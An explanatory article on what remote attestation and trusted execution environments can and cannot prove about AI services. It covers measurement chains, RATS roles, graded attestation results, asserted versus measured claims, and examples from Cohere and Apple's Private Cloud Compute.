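# What remote attestation can and cannot certify about an AI system, model or data workflow

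## How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a distant party checks signed evidence about a machine's software and configuration. A server's operator controls every program on it, so what a program reports about itself proves nothing to a remote user. Attestation instead takes its evidence from a part of the hardware that the operator cannot rewrite. Computer makers have shipped a chip that can do this, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), since 2003, and recent Intel and AMD server processors have comparable functions. AI companies now offer such evidence to customers who would otherwise have to rely on a contract alone.

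Suppose a hospital sends patient letters to an AI summarising service. The service runs on software the hospital did not write, in a data centre nobody from the hospital has visited, and it presents an attestation result before the hospital sends anything. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, opens with a very similar example, in which a healthcare system might refuse to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the document as RFC 9334 in 2023. It defines terms that vendors now use in their own documentation.

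The same procedure can also protect a provider from its customers. Birkholz and colleagues list the use case of a manufacturer that installs an encrypted machine-learning model on devices it sells and wants to keep the model secret from buyers. The manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. In the hospital's case, by contrast, the customer checks a machine on the provider's side.

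### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same value. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, the first certificate is signed with a root key that the checker already trusts, and each later one is signed with the key certified by the one before it.

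In attestation, the root key usually belongs to the company that made the chip. Each chip contains its own private key, and the maker's certificates link the matching public key to the root key. A valid signature therefore indicates that a real chip from that maker produced it, as long as nobody has extracted the private key.

### The protected environment

Providers routinely encrypt data on disks and on the network, but the data is readable in memory while a program works on it, and the operator of an ordinary server can look at it there. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, starts its *Confidential Computing Primer* with this gap. Its service Model Vault Encrypted runs the models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine protected by the processor, whose memory is isolated from the machine's operator. A TEE can also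 produce attestation evidence. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which comes from outside the industry, describes the same arrangement, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

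Cohere uses two versions of the technology, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cohere's *Security Model* puts the customer's prompts and responses and the program that runs the model inside the protected boundary. It excludes the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a physical one), the tools that start and schedule virtual machines, the load balancer, the network, and Cohere's own staff. The operator can still switch the machine off and see when requests arrive and how large they are.

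Isolation alone isn't enough to protect the hospital's letters. A TEE shields whatever code the operator loads into it, and any code inside can read the letters. The operator could load a program that summarises each letter and then sends a copy to a third party, so the hospital also needs to know which code is in the TEE.

### How a measurement is built

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, or a chain of hashes, of the code and configuration loaded into the environment. If a machine loaded a single file, one hash would do. Real machines start in stages, with firmware that loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), which loads everything else, and the measurement has to cover all of them in a value of fixed size. The TPM does this with a register that starts at zero and changes by one rule only:

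`new = H(old || H(component))`

Here H is the hash function and || joins two values into one string. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only send the chip a hash, which the chip joins to the old value. The chip then hashes the combined string and stores the result in the register (Osborn and Challener, 2013).

A chain of three components needs three applications of the rule. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) published a script that recomputes such a chain for TrenchBoot, an open-source project for measured start-up. It begins with a register of zeros and extends it with a loader, a kernel and the small file system that the kernel uses while starting:

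`r1 = H(0 || H(loader))`

`r2 = H(r1 || H(kernel))`

`r3 = H(r2 || H(file system))`

A toy hash makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let each component be a four-digit number, and let H be the remainder after division by 97, written with two digits. The right-hand column shows the effect of changing the last digit of the kernel.

| Step | Original software | Kernel altered by one digit |
|---|---|---|
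| Hash of the loader | 5213 gives 72 | 5213 gives 72 |
| Register after the loader | 0072 gives 72 | 0072 gives 72 |
| Hash of the kernel | 8840 gives 13 | 8841 gives 14 |
| Register after the kernel | 7213 gives 35 | 7214 gives 36 |
| Hash of the file system | 3072 gives 65 | 3072 gives 65 |
| Final register | 3565 gives 73 | 3665 gives 76 |

The final values differ even though the file system is identical in both columns, because the register carries the earlier difference forward. The final value also depends on the loading order. If the machine loaded the same three components with the file system before the kernel, the register would end at 80.

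A real hash function works the same way on bytes instead of digits, except that the two final values would look unrelated. A real function also has to prevent a substitution that the toy allows. A kernel numbered 8937 also leaves the remainder 13, so an attacker could substitute it for 8840 and still end at 73. Osborn and Challener treat the hash as one-to-one, which implies that each register value stands for a single sequence of extensions. Strictly, no function that maps long files to short values is one-to-one. Their argument still holds if nobody can find a second input with the same hash, and no practical way to do this is known for SHA-256.

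The rule also helps when a component is itself malicious. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement once it is recorded, because the hash is one-way. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, so a tampered kernel starts to run only after the loader has recorded its hash. The kernel can then add entries to the register, but it cannot return the register to a clean value without a restart, which would begin the measuring again. A tampered loader is a harder case, because a TPM does not inspect anything itself and relies on other software to supply the values. Such a loader could submit the hash of a good kernel and start a bad one, but the stage before it would already have recorded the tampered loader.

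This reasoning ends at the bottom layer, which nothing else measures. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, that layer is code in read-only memory. A verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

The final register value also does not list what went into it, so machines often keep a log of every component measured. The checker replays this log through the extension rule, and if the result matches the signed register value, the log is complete and unaltered. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* contrasts this with a stricter use, in which someone calculates in advance the exact value that a known set of components must produce and accepts only that value.

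Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes this process on current machines. On Intel hardware, the processor records a measurement of the initial virtual machine in one register as it builds the machine. Four more registers record measurements of the firmware settings, the kernel and operating system, and finally the software that runs the model. In the AMD version, which Cohere runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the hardware measures only a small piece of firmware that emulates a TPM, and the emulated TPM's registers record the rest. One of those registers covers the kernel's command line, a short string of start-up options. The string includes a hash that the kernel uses to check every block of the read-only disk as it reads it, so measuring a few dozen bytes is enough to fix the contents of the entire file system.

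### One exchange, step by step

RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles. The attester is the machine whose state is in question, and it produces evidence, a signed statement of its measurements and other claims. The verifier checks the evidence against an appraisal policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending or withholding a letter. The verifier depends on an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches that the device can produce sound evidence, most often with a certificate for its signing key. The reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect from approved software. One company may play several of these roles. The verifier is separate from the relying party because evidence is intricate and, according to a 2026 specification listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS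 (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it.

In its simplest form, with the hospital as both verifier and relying party, an exchange runs as follows.

1. The protected virtual machine starts. Hardware and early software fill the registers, and the machine generates a pair of encryption keys, of which the private one stays in protected memory.
2. The hospital's software picks a nonce, a random number that it uses once, and sends it to the machine.
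3. The machine passes the nonce to the processor together with some custom data, in this case its new public key. The processor puts both into a report beside the measurements and signs the whole. Prem, another vendor of protected AI services, describes an Intel report as containing the register values, the security versions of the firmware, and a data field for the nonce and anything else the software wants to bind to it.
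4. The hospital's software checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key, and makes sure that nobody has revoked any of them.
5. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. It applies the remaining rules of its policy, for example that debugging is off (a debugger would let the host read the memory) and that the firmware is no older than a set version.
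8. If everything passes, it encrypts the letter with the public key from the report and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Without the nonce, an operator could start the approved software once, record the evidence, load something else and send the same evidence to every customer who asks. A signed timestamp is an alternative, but Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the host they are supposed to guard against. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the register values it covers may date from a start-up weeks earlier.

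The custom data tie the report to the connection. The hospital encrypts the letter with a public key contained in the signed report, and only the environment that holds the matching private key can decrypt it. How well this protects against relayed evidence or stolen signing keys depends on details of the hardware and the protocol.

Under RFC 9334, a policy can require a claim to equal a reference value, or it can accept any member of a set, a value within a range, or a value that agrees with another claim in the same evidence. A provider can therefore patch its software without locking out customers, because the policy can list both the old and new versions until the old machines are gone. Two verifiers with different policies can also reach different results from the same evidence, each correct under its own policy.

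### Passports and background checks

RFC 9334 describes two ways for evidence to reach the verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a government-issued passport at a border. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its choice, as an employer checks an applicant's degree with a university. If the relying party and the verifier share one machine, no forwarding is necessary.

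Cohere uses both. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer installs a proxy, a small program through which all requests to the model pass, and the proxy follows whichever route the hardware at the other end requires. For a hospital with such a service the roles would fall out like this:

| | AMD machine | Intel machine (passport) |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Protected virtual machine and its graphics processor | The same |
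| Endorser | AMD, and NVIDIA for the graphics processor | Intel, and NVIDIA for the graphics processor |
| Reference value provider | Cohere, and NVIDIA for the graphics processor | The same |
| Verifier | The proxy, on the hospital's own computer | Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs |
| Source of the nonce | The proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the hospital receives | Raw evidence | A signed token, valid for a few minutes |
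| Relying party | The hospital, through the proxy | The same |

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the service's public key and evaluates the answer itself. It takes the policy from Cohere's public repository and installs a release only after checking its signature, which is recorded in a public log. On Intel machines, Intel's service runs its own nonce exchange with the virtual machine, so the proxy never sends a nonce. Intel's service issues a token only if the policy matches. The proxy then checks Intel's signature, the policy result, the expiry time, and the link between the token and the encryption key. On both routes, NVIDIA's service examines the graphics processor, so even a hospital that does its own verification relies on one outside service.

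The passport model is convenient because the hospital needs to trust one signing key and can ignore the format of the evidence, and the same token works for many customers. In exchange, the hospital accepts a result that may be some minutes old, from a verifier it did not choose. Cohere calls the verification independent, and it is independent of Cohere, but Intel makes the processor, certifies its keys and verifies its evidence. A customer who worries about this can ask for what Intel calls Faithful Verification, a cryptographic proof that the verification service ran unmodified code inside Intel's TEEs. RFC 9334 allows for this, since a verifier can act as an attester toward the relying party. The proof guards against a rogue employee or a break-in at the service, but not against a fault in Intel's hardware or root keys, because it depends on those as well.

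The background check does not use Intel's service and gives the hospital more control, although Cohere also supplies the proxy that performs the check. With either method, the hospital compares Cohere's machine against a list of approved measurements that Cohere itself publishes.

Where the check happens matters as much as who performs it. Cohere's web application displays a green shield next to each protected model, and customers can click to see the measurements. Cohere warns them not to rely on this display because it isn't tied to the connection that carries their data, so looking at the shield verifies nothing about that connection. The proxy protects the data by refusing to connect when a check fails.

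### What the hospital wants to know

Suppose that every check passes. The proxy has seen a valid signature, the right nonce, a set of register values that match a list, some version numbers, a public key, and a flag that says debugging is off. The people at the hospital who have to approve the service think in other terms. They would put questions like these to the supplier:

- Is this the software that our reviewers examined, or a later build with the same name?
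- Is the model the one in the contract? A provider could save money by quietly switching to a smaller one.
- Is the model safe for this work? A summary that drops an allergy or invents a dose could injure a patient.
- Are the letters deleted afterwards? Cohere advertises zero data retention for its service, and on the same page describes the service's protections as "verifiable, not just contractual".
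- If the service is an agent, a model that can call other programs on its own initiative, what does it do with the letters? It might look up a patient in a second database, or send a summary to a general practitioner at an address it found in the text.

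## What a passing result states

A machine passes attestation when all four checks in the hospital's exchange succeed: the signature verifies, the measurements are among the reference values, the configuration satisfies the appraisal policy, and the nonce matches. For evidence E, reference values R, policy P and nonce n, the definition fits on one line:

`pass = signature_valid(E) and measurement(E) in R and P(configuration(E)) and nonce(E) = n`

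Every term on the right is either a value in the message or something the verifier held before the message arrived. Birkholz and colleagues describe the result just as narrowly. In its simplest form, it is a yes or no on compliance with one verifier's policy.

The hospital asked about other things, such as whether the service deletes the letters. A pass is one step in an argument that the service has a property like this, and the other steps are premises that somebody has to establish by other means.

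### Four premises

Let C be "the service keeps no copy of a letter after it returns the summary", and suppose that the hospital's reviewers examined release 4.2 of the software. The argument from the pass to C needs four premises:

1. Genuineness: the evidence is true, and it describes the machine that will receive the letters, in its present state.
2. Coverage: the measurement includes everything on which C depends.
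3. Reference: the expected value really is the hash of the artefact named beside it, here release 4.2.
4. Property: that artefact has C.

If genuineness holds, the machine that will receive the letters loaded components with the reported hash. A passing result means that this hash is on the list. If the list is right, the hash belongs to release 4.2, and since nobody can find a second input with the same hash, the machine loaded release 4.2. If coverage holds, nothing unmeasured decides whether the service keeps copies. So if release 4.2 keeps no copies, the service keeps none. If any of these premises is missing, the conclusion no longer follows, although it may still be true.

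Of these four premises, the exchange tests only genuineness. A valid signature and a matching nonce are evidence for it but don't prove it. Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip of the right make. The attacker signs a report that contains the correct values for release 4.2, the hospital's nonce and their own encryption key. The list is accurate, the measurement would have covered everything, and the real release 4.2 keeps no copies. But the letters go to a server that runs something else, so genuineness has failed. Genuineness can also fail when the evidence is true but describes the wrong machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. A check that admits every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer is too weak for that company. Similarly,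 a policy that accepts any genuine processor would accept one in a building the hospital doesn't know about. The machine's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as unavoidable and aim only to keep the evidence recent.

Coverage fails if, for example, the software reads its settings at start-up from a file on the provider's network that the machine never hashes. The reviewers tested release 4.2 with its supplied settings, which switch logging off, but the operator's file switches logging on. The software then logs the letters, even though the machine is genuine, the release is the right one and every register matches.

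A failure of reference can happen without bad faith. An engineer might rebuild release 4.2 with request logging to help one customer trace an error, then enter the new hash in the public list under the old label. The hospital's machine is genuine and the measurement covers everything, including settings, but the machine runs a program that nobody at the hospital has examined. If the build were reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source code always produces the same hash, the hospital could compile the published source and would see that its hash differed from the listed one.

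Attestation has the least bearing on the property premise. Suppose the machine runs exactly the release the reviewers approved, but they missed a fault. When a letter makes the program crash, the program saves the contents of its memory, including the letter, in a crash report for the developers. Attestation still works correctly and gives the hospital excellent evidence that it is using the approved release, but it doesn't reveal the fault.

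The conclusion needs all four premises, so the hospital can't be more confident in it than in the least certain premise. If the hospital, after seeing a pass, is 95 per cent confident in each premise, its confidence that all four hold is between 80 per cent (if no two failures would ever coincide) and 95 per cent (if the failures would always occur together). Better chips that raised its confidence in genuineness to 99.9 per cent would lift the lower figure to about 85 per cent and leave the upper one unchanged. If the hospital were only 50 per cent confident that release 4.2 deletes letters, no hardware improvement could raise its confidence in the conclusion above 50 per cent.

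A failed check does not prove that C is false. If a provider repairs the crash-report fault, the software's hash changes, and the repaired version fails until the hospital adds the new hash to its list. Birkholz and colleagues write that a negative result can mean several things, including that the machine needs remediation or that the verifier could not authenticate the evidence. The hospital should still withhold the letter, because a relying party in their architecture initially assumes that a machine does not comply.

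### Who writes the policy

A pass is relative to a policy that somebody wrote. In an early draft of the architecture (IETF, 2020), the verifier owner configures the rules for appraising evidence, and the relying party owner configures the rules for acting on a result. In the hospital case, the hospital is the relying party owner. The verifier owner could also be the hospital, or it could be the chip maker, an outside firm, or the provider whose machine is being examined.

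In the last arrangement, the provider can pass a policy it wrote itself. It adds the hash of whatever software it runs to the reference values, and the verifier then truthfully reports compliance. The hospital learns only that the provider is running software the provider has approved.

A policy can also be too lax. Suppose a machine reports firmware version 7 with debugging switched on, and the chip maker fixed a flaw in version 9 that had let the host read protected memory. A strict policy requires at least version 9 and no debugging, so the machine fails both requirements. A lax policy requires at least version 5 and has no rule about debugging, so the same evidence passes, even though the operator can read the letters through either the debugger or the flaw. Someone who sees only the word "passed" cannot tell which policy the verifier applied.

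Policies are often lax for ordinary reasons. Engineers relax the rule against debugging to trace a fault and forget to restore it, or a firmware update takes weeks because it requires restarts across a whole data centre, and a strict policy would cut customers off in the meantime. A provider that publishes its policy, as Cohere does, at least lets customers who read it look for such gaps, though missing rules are harder to spot than bad ones.

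The hospital could write its own policy instead, but it would need to know which firmware versions matter for every processor the provider uses and examine each new release before adding it to the list. Few hospitals have the staff for this. An independent body could do the work for many customers, who would then depend on its diligence.

### Graded results: AR4SI and EAR

A bare yes or no does not show which check failed or which checks the verifier never made. Two drafts from the IETF's remote attestation working group would replace it with a more detailed result. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a vocabulary for results, known as AR4SI. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines EAR, the signed message that carries results in that vocabulary. Both drafts will expire in November 2026 unless someone renews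 them, and the AR4SI draft still has placeholder text for its security considerations.

AR4SI divides trustworthiness into eight facets. The verifier may give each one a whole number from -128 to 127, and these numbers make up the trustworthiness vector. The verifier affirms a facet with a value from 2 to 31, warns about it with 32 to 95, and declares the machine untrustworthy in that respect with 96 to 127, a tier called "contraindicated". The values -1, 0 and 1 make no assertion. Vendors can assign their own reasons to the remaining negative numbers, which fall into the same tiers. If several values apply to a facet, the verifier must start from the worst tier, so that a good result for something else cannot hide a known vulnerability.

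| Facet | Meaning of the value 2 | Example of a worse value |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Known and approved | 32: exposes known vulnerabilities |
| Executables | Only approved code loaded, during and after start-up | 33: unrecognised code in memory |
| File system | Only approved files found | 32: unrecognised files present |
| Hardware | Genuine and supported | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities |
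| Instance identity | Recognised, and not known to be compromised | 97: not recognised, though it should be |
| Runtime opacity | Memory encrypted and hidden from the host | 32: hidden from other programs, but not encrypted against the operator |
| Sourced data | All essential input comes from machines that passed attestation | 32: input comes from unattested machines |
| Storage opacity | Stored secrets encrypted with keys that stay in hardware | 32: encrypted, without hardware-backed keys |

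Small differences between values can matter a lot. For executables, the value 3 is also affirming, but it covers only code loaded during start-up. A service could keep its 3 even if it fetches an extra module an hour later and that module reads the letters. For hardware, the value 32 means that the chip is genuine and comes from the stated maker, but has a security flaw that the verifier knows about. A policy that checks only whether the chip is genuine would accept it.

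None of the eight facets covers whether a summary is good or whether a letter was deleted. The facet for sourced data, which seems closest to the hospital's concerns, grades where the input came from, so letters typed on the hospital's ordinary, unattested office computers would receive a warning.

The value 0 means that the evidence was insufficient for a conclusion, not that the verifier found no problems. Voit and colleagues tell relying parties to treat it exactly as if the verifier had made no claim about the facet, so it gives the hospital no grounds for trusting the machine in that respect.

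An EAR message contains the time of issue, the identity of the verifier and a separate appraisal for each attester, since one physical machine may contain several. Each appraisal has an overall status, which cannot be better than the worst tier in its vector. The requester can ask the verifier to send the status without the vector, but Fossati and colleagues advise against this because it loses information. A message can also include two nonces, one to show that the result is recent and the other to show that the underlying evidence is.

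The overall status can hide gaps in an appraisal, as one of Fossati and colleagues' examples shows. A machine built on Arm's confidential-computing design has one appraisal for the platform and one for the protected workload, which would contain the hospital's summariser. Both have the status "affirming". The platform's vector has affirming values for identity, executables and hardware. The workload's vector has an affirming value for identity but no value for executables. Fossati and colleagues explain that the platform's verifier may not have reference values for the workload, in which case whoever receives the result has to complete the appraisal. A hospital that looked only at the two statuses would send its letters to a program that nobody had checked against reference values.

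EAR has an optional field for the policies that the verifier applied, but it contains only their identifiers. The hospital needs a policy's full text to learn whether it allows debugging. Voit and colleagues leave it to each verifier to publish what kinds of evaluation it performs, and they treat proof of how it derived a particular value as out of scope.

### A verifier at work

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) reports what a real verifier returned in an experiment. This August 2026 IETF draft proposes linking an AI agent's records of its own actions to attestation evidence. Anyone can submit such a draft, and no working group has adopted this one. Sokolov ran Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, against a TPM emulated in software. The setup stored the hash of an invented action record in one register, and the emulated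 TPM signed the combined value of four registers. Sokolov had already given the verifier that combined value as the reference value.

The verifier then appraised the expected state and two altered versions:

| Evidence submitted | Executables | Other facets | Overall status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers match the reference value | 2 | 0 | Affirming |
| One register holds a different hash | 33 | 0 | Contraindicated |
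| One byte changed in the signed data, so the signature no longer verifies | 99 | 99 | Contraindicated |

In AR4SI, the value 99 means that the evidence failed cryptographic validation. It appears on every facet because a report with a broken signature supports no conclusion about any of them. In the second case, the verifier assigned a value from the warning tier but an overall status worse than that tier. EAR permits this because the rule only prevents a status from being too favourable.

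The 2 for executables in the first row means, by definition, that the machine has loaded only approved code, both during and after start-up. In this run the verifier established that a signature was valid and that a hash matched one Sokolov had supplied. The 33 in the second row means that memory contains unrecognised code, although only the hash of an action record had changed. The verifier could not inspect programs. Its scheme assigns one statement about them to a match and another to a mismatch, and whether that statement is true depends on what the hash covers and what reference value it is compared with.

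The machine in the first row also had no hardware root of trust, because its TPM was an ordinary program. Its hardware facet was 0, but its overall status was still "affirming". Voit and colleagues describe a procedure in which the relying party names the facets it considers mandatory and admits a machine only if all of them are affirming and no disqualifying facet is contraindicated. If the hospital made executables, hardware and runtime opacity mandatory, Sokolov's emulated machine would get no letters. The procedure also discards claims that a type of hardware cannot support, such as a claim that memory is hidden from the operator on a machine with only a TPM.

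The run also exposed a gap in the verifier. The emulated TPM had signed the session's nonce into its report, but Veraison's reference scheme for TPMs never compared it with the nonce that the verifier expected. Sokolov did not test this with an old report, but without the comparison, a correctly signed report from an earlier session could still have come back as "affirming". By the definition at the start of this section, that would not be a pass, since only three of the four checks took place. Sokolov proposes that the scheme extract the signed nonce and that the policy reject evidence whose nonce differs from the expected one. The scheme is a community reference implementation, not a commercial service, but in any attestation protocol a nonce has no effect unless a policy compares it with the expected value.

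### Measured and asserted claims

So far the evidence has consisted mostly of hashes, but AI providers would also like to attest to things such as where the training data came from and how long a service keeps what it receives. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes claims for this purpose. The Entity Attestation Token is a general format for signed claims, which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in 2025, and a profile adapts it to one use. Like Sokolov's document, this profile is an individual proposal, not a standard. Version 01, from February 2026, expired on 27 August, and no other version appears to have replaced it.

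The proposal includes both measured and asserted claims. The attested machine computes a measured claim from the thing itself, for example by hashing a model's weights file. An asserted claim is one that a person or program wrote into the evidence. The signature protects both kinds from alteration on the way to the verifier, but it does not show that an asserted claim is true.

| Claim in the profile | Form | What remains open after the signature verifies |
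|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of weights and architecture | What the model does |
| Input policy | Hash of a policy document | Whether the agent follows the policy |
| Training data | Text, an identifier | Whether the developer trained the model on that dataset |
| Privacy epsilon | Number | Whether training used the privacy method at all |
| Data retention | Text such as "none", "session" or "24h" | Whether any program deletes the data |
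| Allowed interfaces | List of addresses | Whether anything blocks other addresses |

Epsilon comes from differential privacy, a method of training that limits how much any one person's record can influence the finished model. In the basic definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e to the power of epsilon. The example token in the profile has an epsilon of 0.5, or a factor of about 1.65. Epsilon describes the training procedure, which may have happened months earlier on other machines. The machine that answers the hospital cannot compute epsilon from the weights, so it can only report a number that someone supplied.

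The retention claim is even weaker, because a service could report "none" while writing every letter to disk, and the signature would still verify. The list of allowed interfaces might be the actual configuration of a firewall inside the protected environment or a description that nothing enforces, and the profile defines the same field for both.

A model hash doesn't by itself show that the model was measured, because the agent's software could have copied the same value from a settings file. Messous and colleagues guard against this with a chain in which the protected environment, or another trusted layer beneath the agent, measures the model, so that the agent does not report on itself. That chain isn't available for models that an agent reaches through another company's cloud service. For those models, the profile calls for a model identifier, which the verifier compares with a statement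 from the provider, so the verifier has to trust the provider about the model's identity.

In the profile's brief security considerations, Messous and colleagues recommend that implementers bind the claims to hardware-rooted attestation "where available", use a nonce or an expiry time against replay, and compute the model hash from the stored file rather than from the numbers in memory. An expiry time alone would still let someone replay a token until it expired. They also advise verifiers to check claims against authoritative registries, and give a catalogue of model hashes as an example. That works for a hash, but they don't explain how a verifier might check an epsilon or a retention period. A registry probably couldn't confirm either one without an auditor who had watched the training or inspected the disks.

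All these points are recommendations, so a token with no link to hardware could still conform. Yet the introduction promises "verifiable evidence" about both training provenance and the model. In one use case, a telecommunications agent is supposed to prove that its training data complied with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, by presenting a list of two country codes and an epsilon. These values cannot prove compliance, partly because they contain no information about whether the developer had a lawful basis for using the data.

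Asserted claims have some value. In the profile's layered example, the operator of the AI agent signs the agent's part of the token, so if the retention claim were false, the hospital could produce the operator's signed statement in a dispute. A contract offers much the same protection. The token adds a date and a machine-readable form, so software can refuse a service whose stated retention period is too long.

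EAR preserves part of the distinction by using separate fields for claims taken from the evidence and claims the verifier added on its own authority. But the first field mixes measured and asserted claims, so a model hash and an epsilon would appear next to each other with nothing to show which was measured. The relying party has to know how the machine obtained each one.

A provider can sometimes replace an asserted claim with a measured one. Instead of stating "none", it could supply the source code and a measurement of the complete program that handles the letters, including its settings. The hospital would then know which program runs, but it would have to examine the code to find out whether the program keeps no copies.

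## Why known software is not thereby correct software

The hospital wants to know whether the summariser keeps copies of its letters, but the 32-byte hash it starts from contains no information about what the program does. The hospital also needs evidence of which program the hash identifies (the premise of reference) and of whether that program keeps copies (the premise of property). A provider can support these premises with published source code, a reproducible build, a public log of releases and a review of the code.

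### From a hash to a reviewed program

A compiler turns source code into the binary file that a machine loads. Once the provider publishes the source of release 4.2, anyone can search it for a line that writes letters to disk. But the machine measures only the binary, so the provider could publish clean source while running a binary compiled from different code.

A reproducible build lets outsiders test for this. Ordinary compilation often produces a different file each time, because the tools record the date, folder names or order of the input files in it. If the hospital compiled such a program and got a hash that differed from the listed one, the cause could be a hidden change or just a timestamp. When engineers fix the compiler version, the date and the file order, they get identical files every time, so a timestamp can no longer explain a mismatch. *What Is Confidential Computing, What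 It Isn't* describes a certificate authority that works this way on Amazon's servers, in a post on the security practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk. The authority's protected environment has one image with one measurement, and anyone who has the source can compute the expected value.

Few machines are that simple. The same post argues that the reference values for ordinary TPM-based attestation largely don't exist, because a varied fleet needs one for every combination of firmware, boot loader, kernel and configuration. If a data centre had five firmware versions, four boot loaders, ten kernels and six configurations, a single register covering them all could have 1,200 legitimate values.

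A rebuild also relies on the compiler. Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can insert a back door that does not appear in any source code, including the compiler's own. Everyone who rebuilt release 4.2 with the same doctored compiler would get the same hash and the same back door.

None of this stops a provider from publishing trustworthy source code for everybody while running a special build for one customer. A release log stops this by keeping a public list of release hashes that its operator can only add to. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. It then signs the root. To show that release 4.2 is among a million entries, the operator sends about twenty hashes, from which the hospital's software recomputes the root. A similar short proof shows that a newer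 root still includes every older entry. An operator could give the hospital one root and the reviewers another, so customers or independent witnesses have to compare the roots they receive.

If the hospital's software rejects any measurement that isn't in the log, the provider can run its special build only after listing the hash in public. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious build but doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software. If the log contains only hashes, it gives inspectors no code to examine.

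The group argues that a hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. Since nobody can audit everything, it suggests that all customers of a vendor rely on one vetted audit, and that vendors publish their binaries for wider scrutiny. But an audit applies only to a particular version. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the source code for version 0.3.2 of the launcher in Google's Confidential Space, a service for running programs in protected virtual machines. A later version has a different hash and may contain new faults, so a customer who relies on the review has to check which version the attestation evidence describes.

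### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined most of these steps in one service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, starts from a problem much like the hospital's. When a cloud service promises not to log some kind of data, researchers generally cannot check, and a new version could accidentally begin logging it without anyone outside noticing.

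Apple keeps an append-only log with the measurements of all the code in every production release. A user's device encrypts its request so that only PCC nodes (individual servers) whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the binaries, which researchers can compare with the logged measurements. The nodes load these same files, so researchers don't need a reproducible build to connect what they examine with what runs, but compiled code is much harder to read than source code.

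Apple releases source code for only some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the code that builds and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the filter for log messages that leave a node. It also introduces the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software, with minor modifications, on a Mac. Researchers can start any release there, send requests to demonstration models, and alter or debug the software.

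Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of its log entry, or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A device can therefore send personal data to servers running a release that outside researchers cannot yet examine. Researchers could still discover a malicious build later, because Apple couldn't remove the log entry without detection, but by then the build might have handled weeks of requests.

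Apple also designed the nodes to make it easier to establish that, as it promises, no user data remains after the response. A node encrypts its data volume with random keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves. To confirm that nothing survives a restart, a reviewer can concentrate on how the node handles these keys, without tracing every program that writes to disk. Between restarts, more depends on the software, because the program that runs the model has to delete each request's data when it finishes. The nodes have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, so an engineer fixing an outage can't copy requests by accident.

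Apple has also commissioned an outside audit, but it covers the company's controls over the system that provisions PCC nodes. Customers who want to know whether the node software itself has a fault still depend on the people who inspect the binaries.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, users have to trust all the software from the firmware to the application, and Apple will publish all the binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it too. At the announcement, the full protections were still due to arrive gradually over a summer preview.

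Software needs a new review when its design changes, as Google's Private AI Compute shows. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of the server software and the results of an independent audit. The service has so far erased all context at the end of each task. Google now plans to add a memory that lasts across sessions, in encrypted storage whose keys stay on users' devices. A release with this memory could appear in the record and pass attestation as earlier releases did. But its privacy would depend on protecting the keys instead of deleting the data, so a finding that the old release kept nothing would not apply to it.

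### A flaw in measured code

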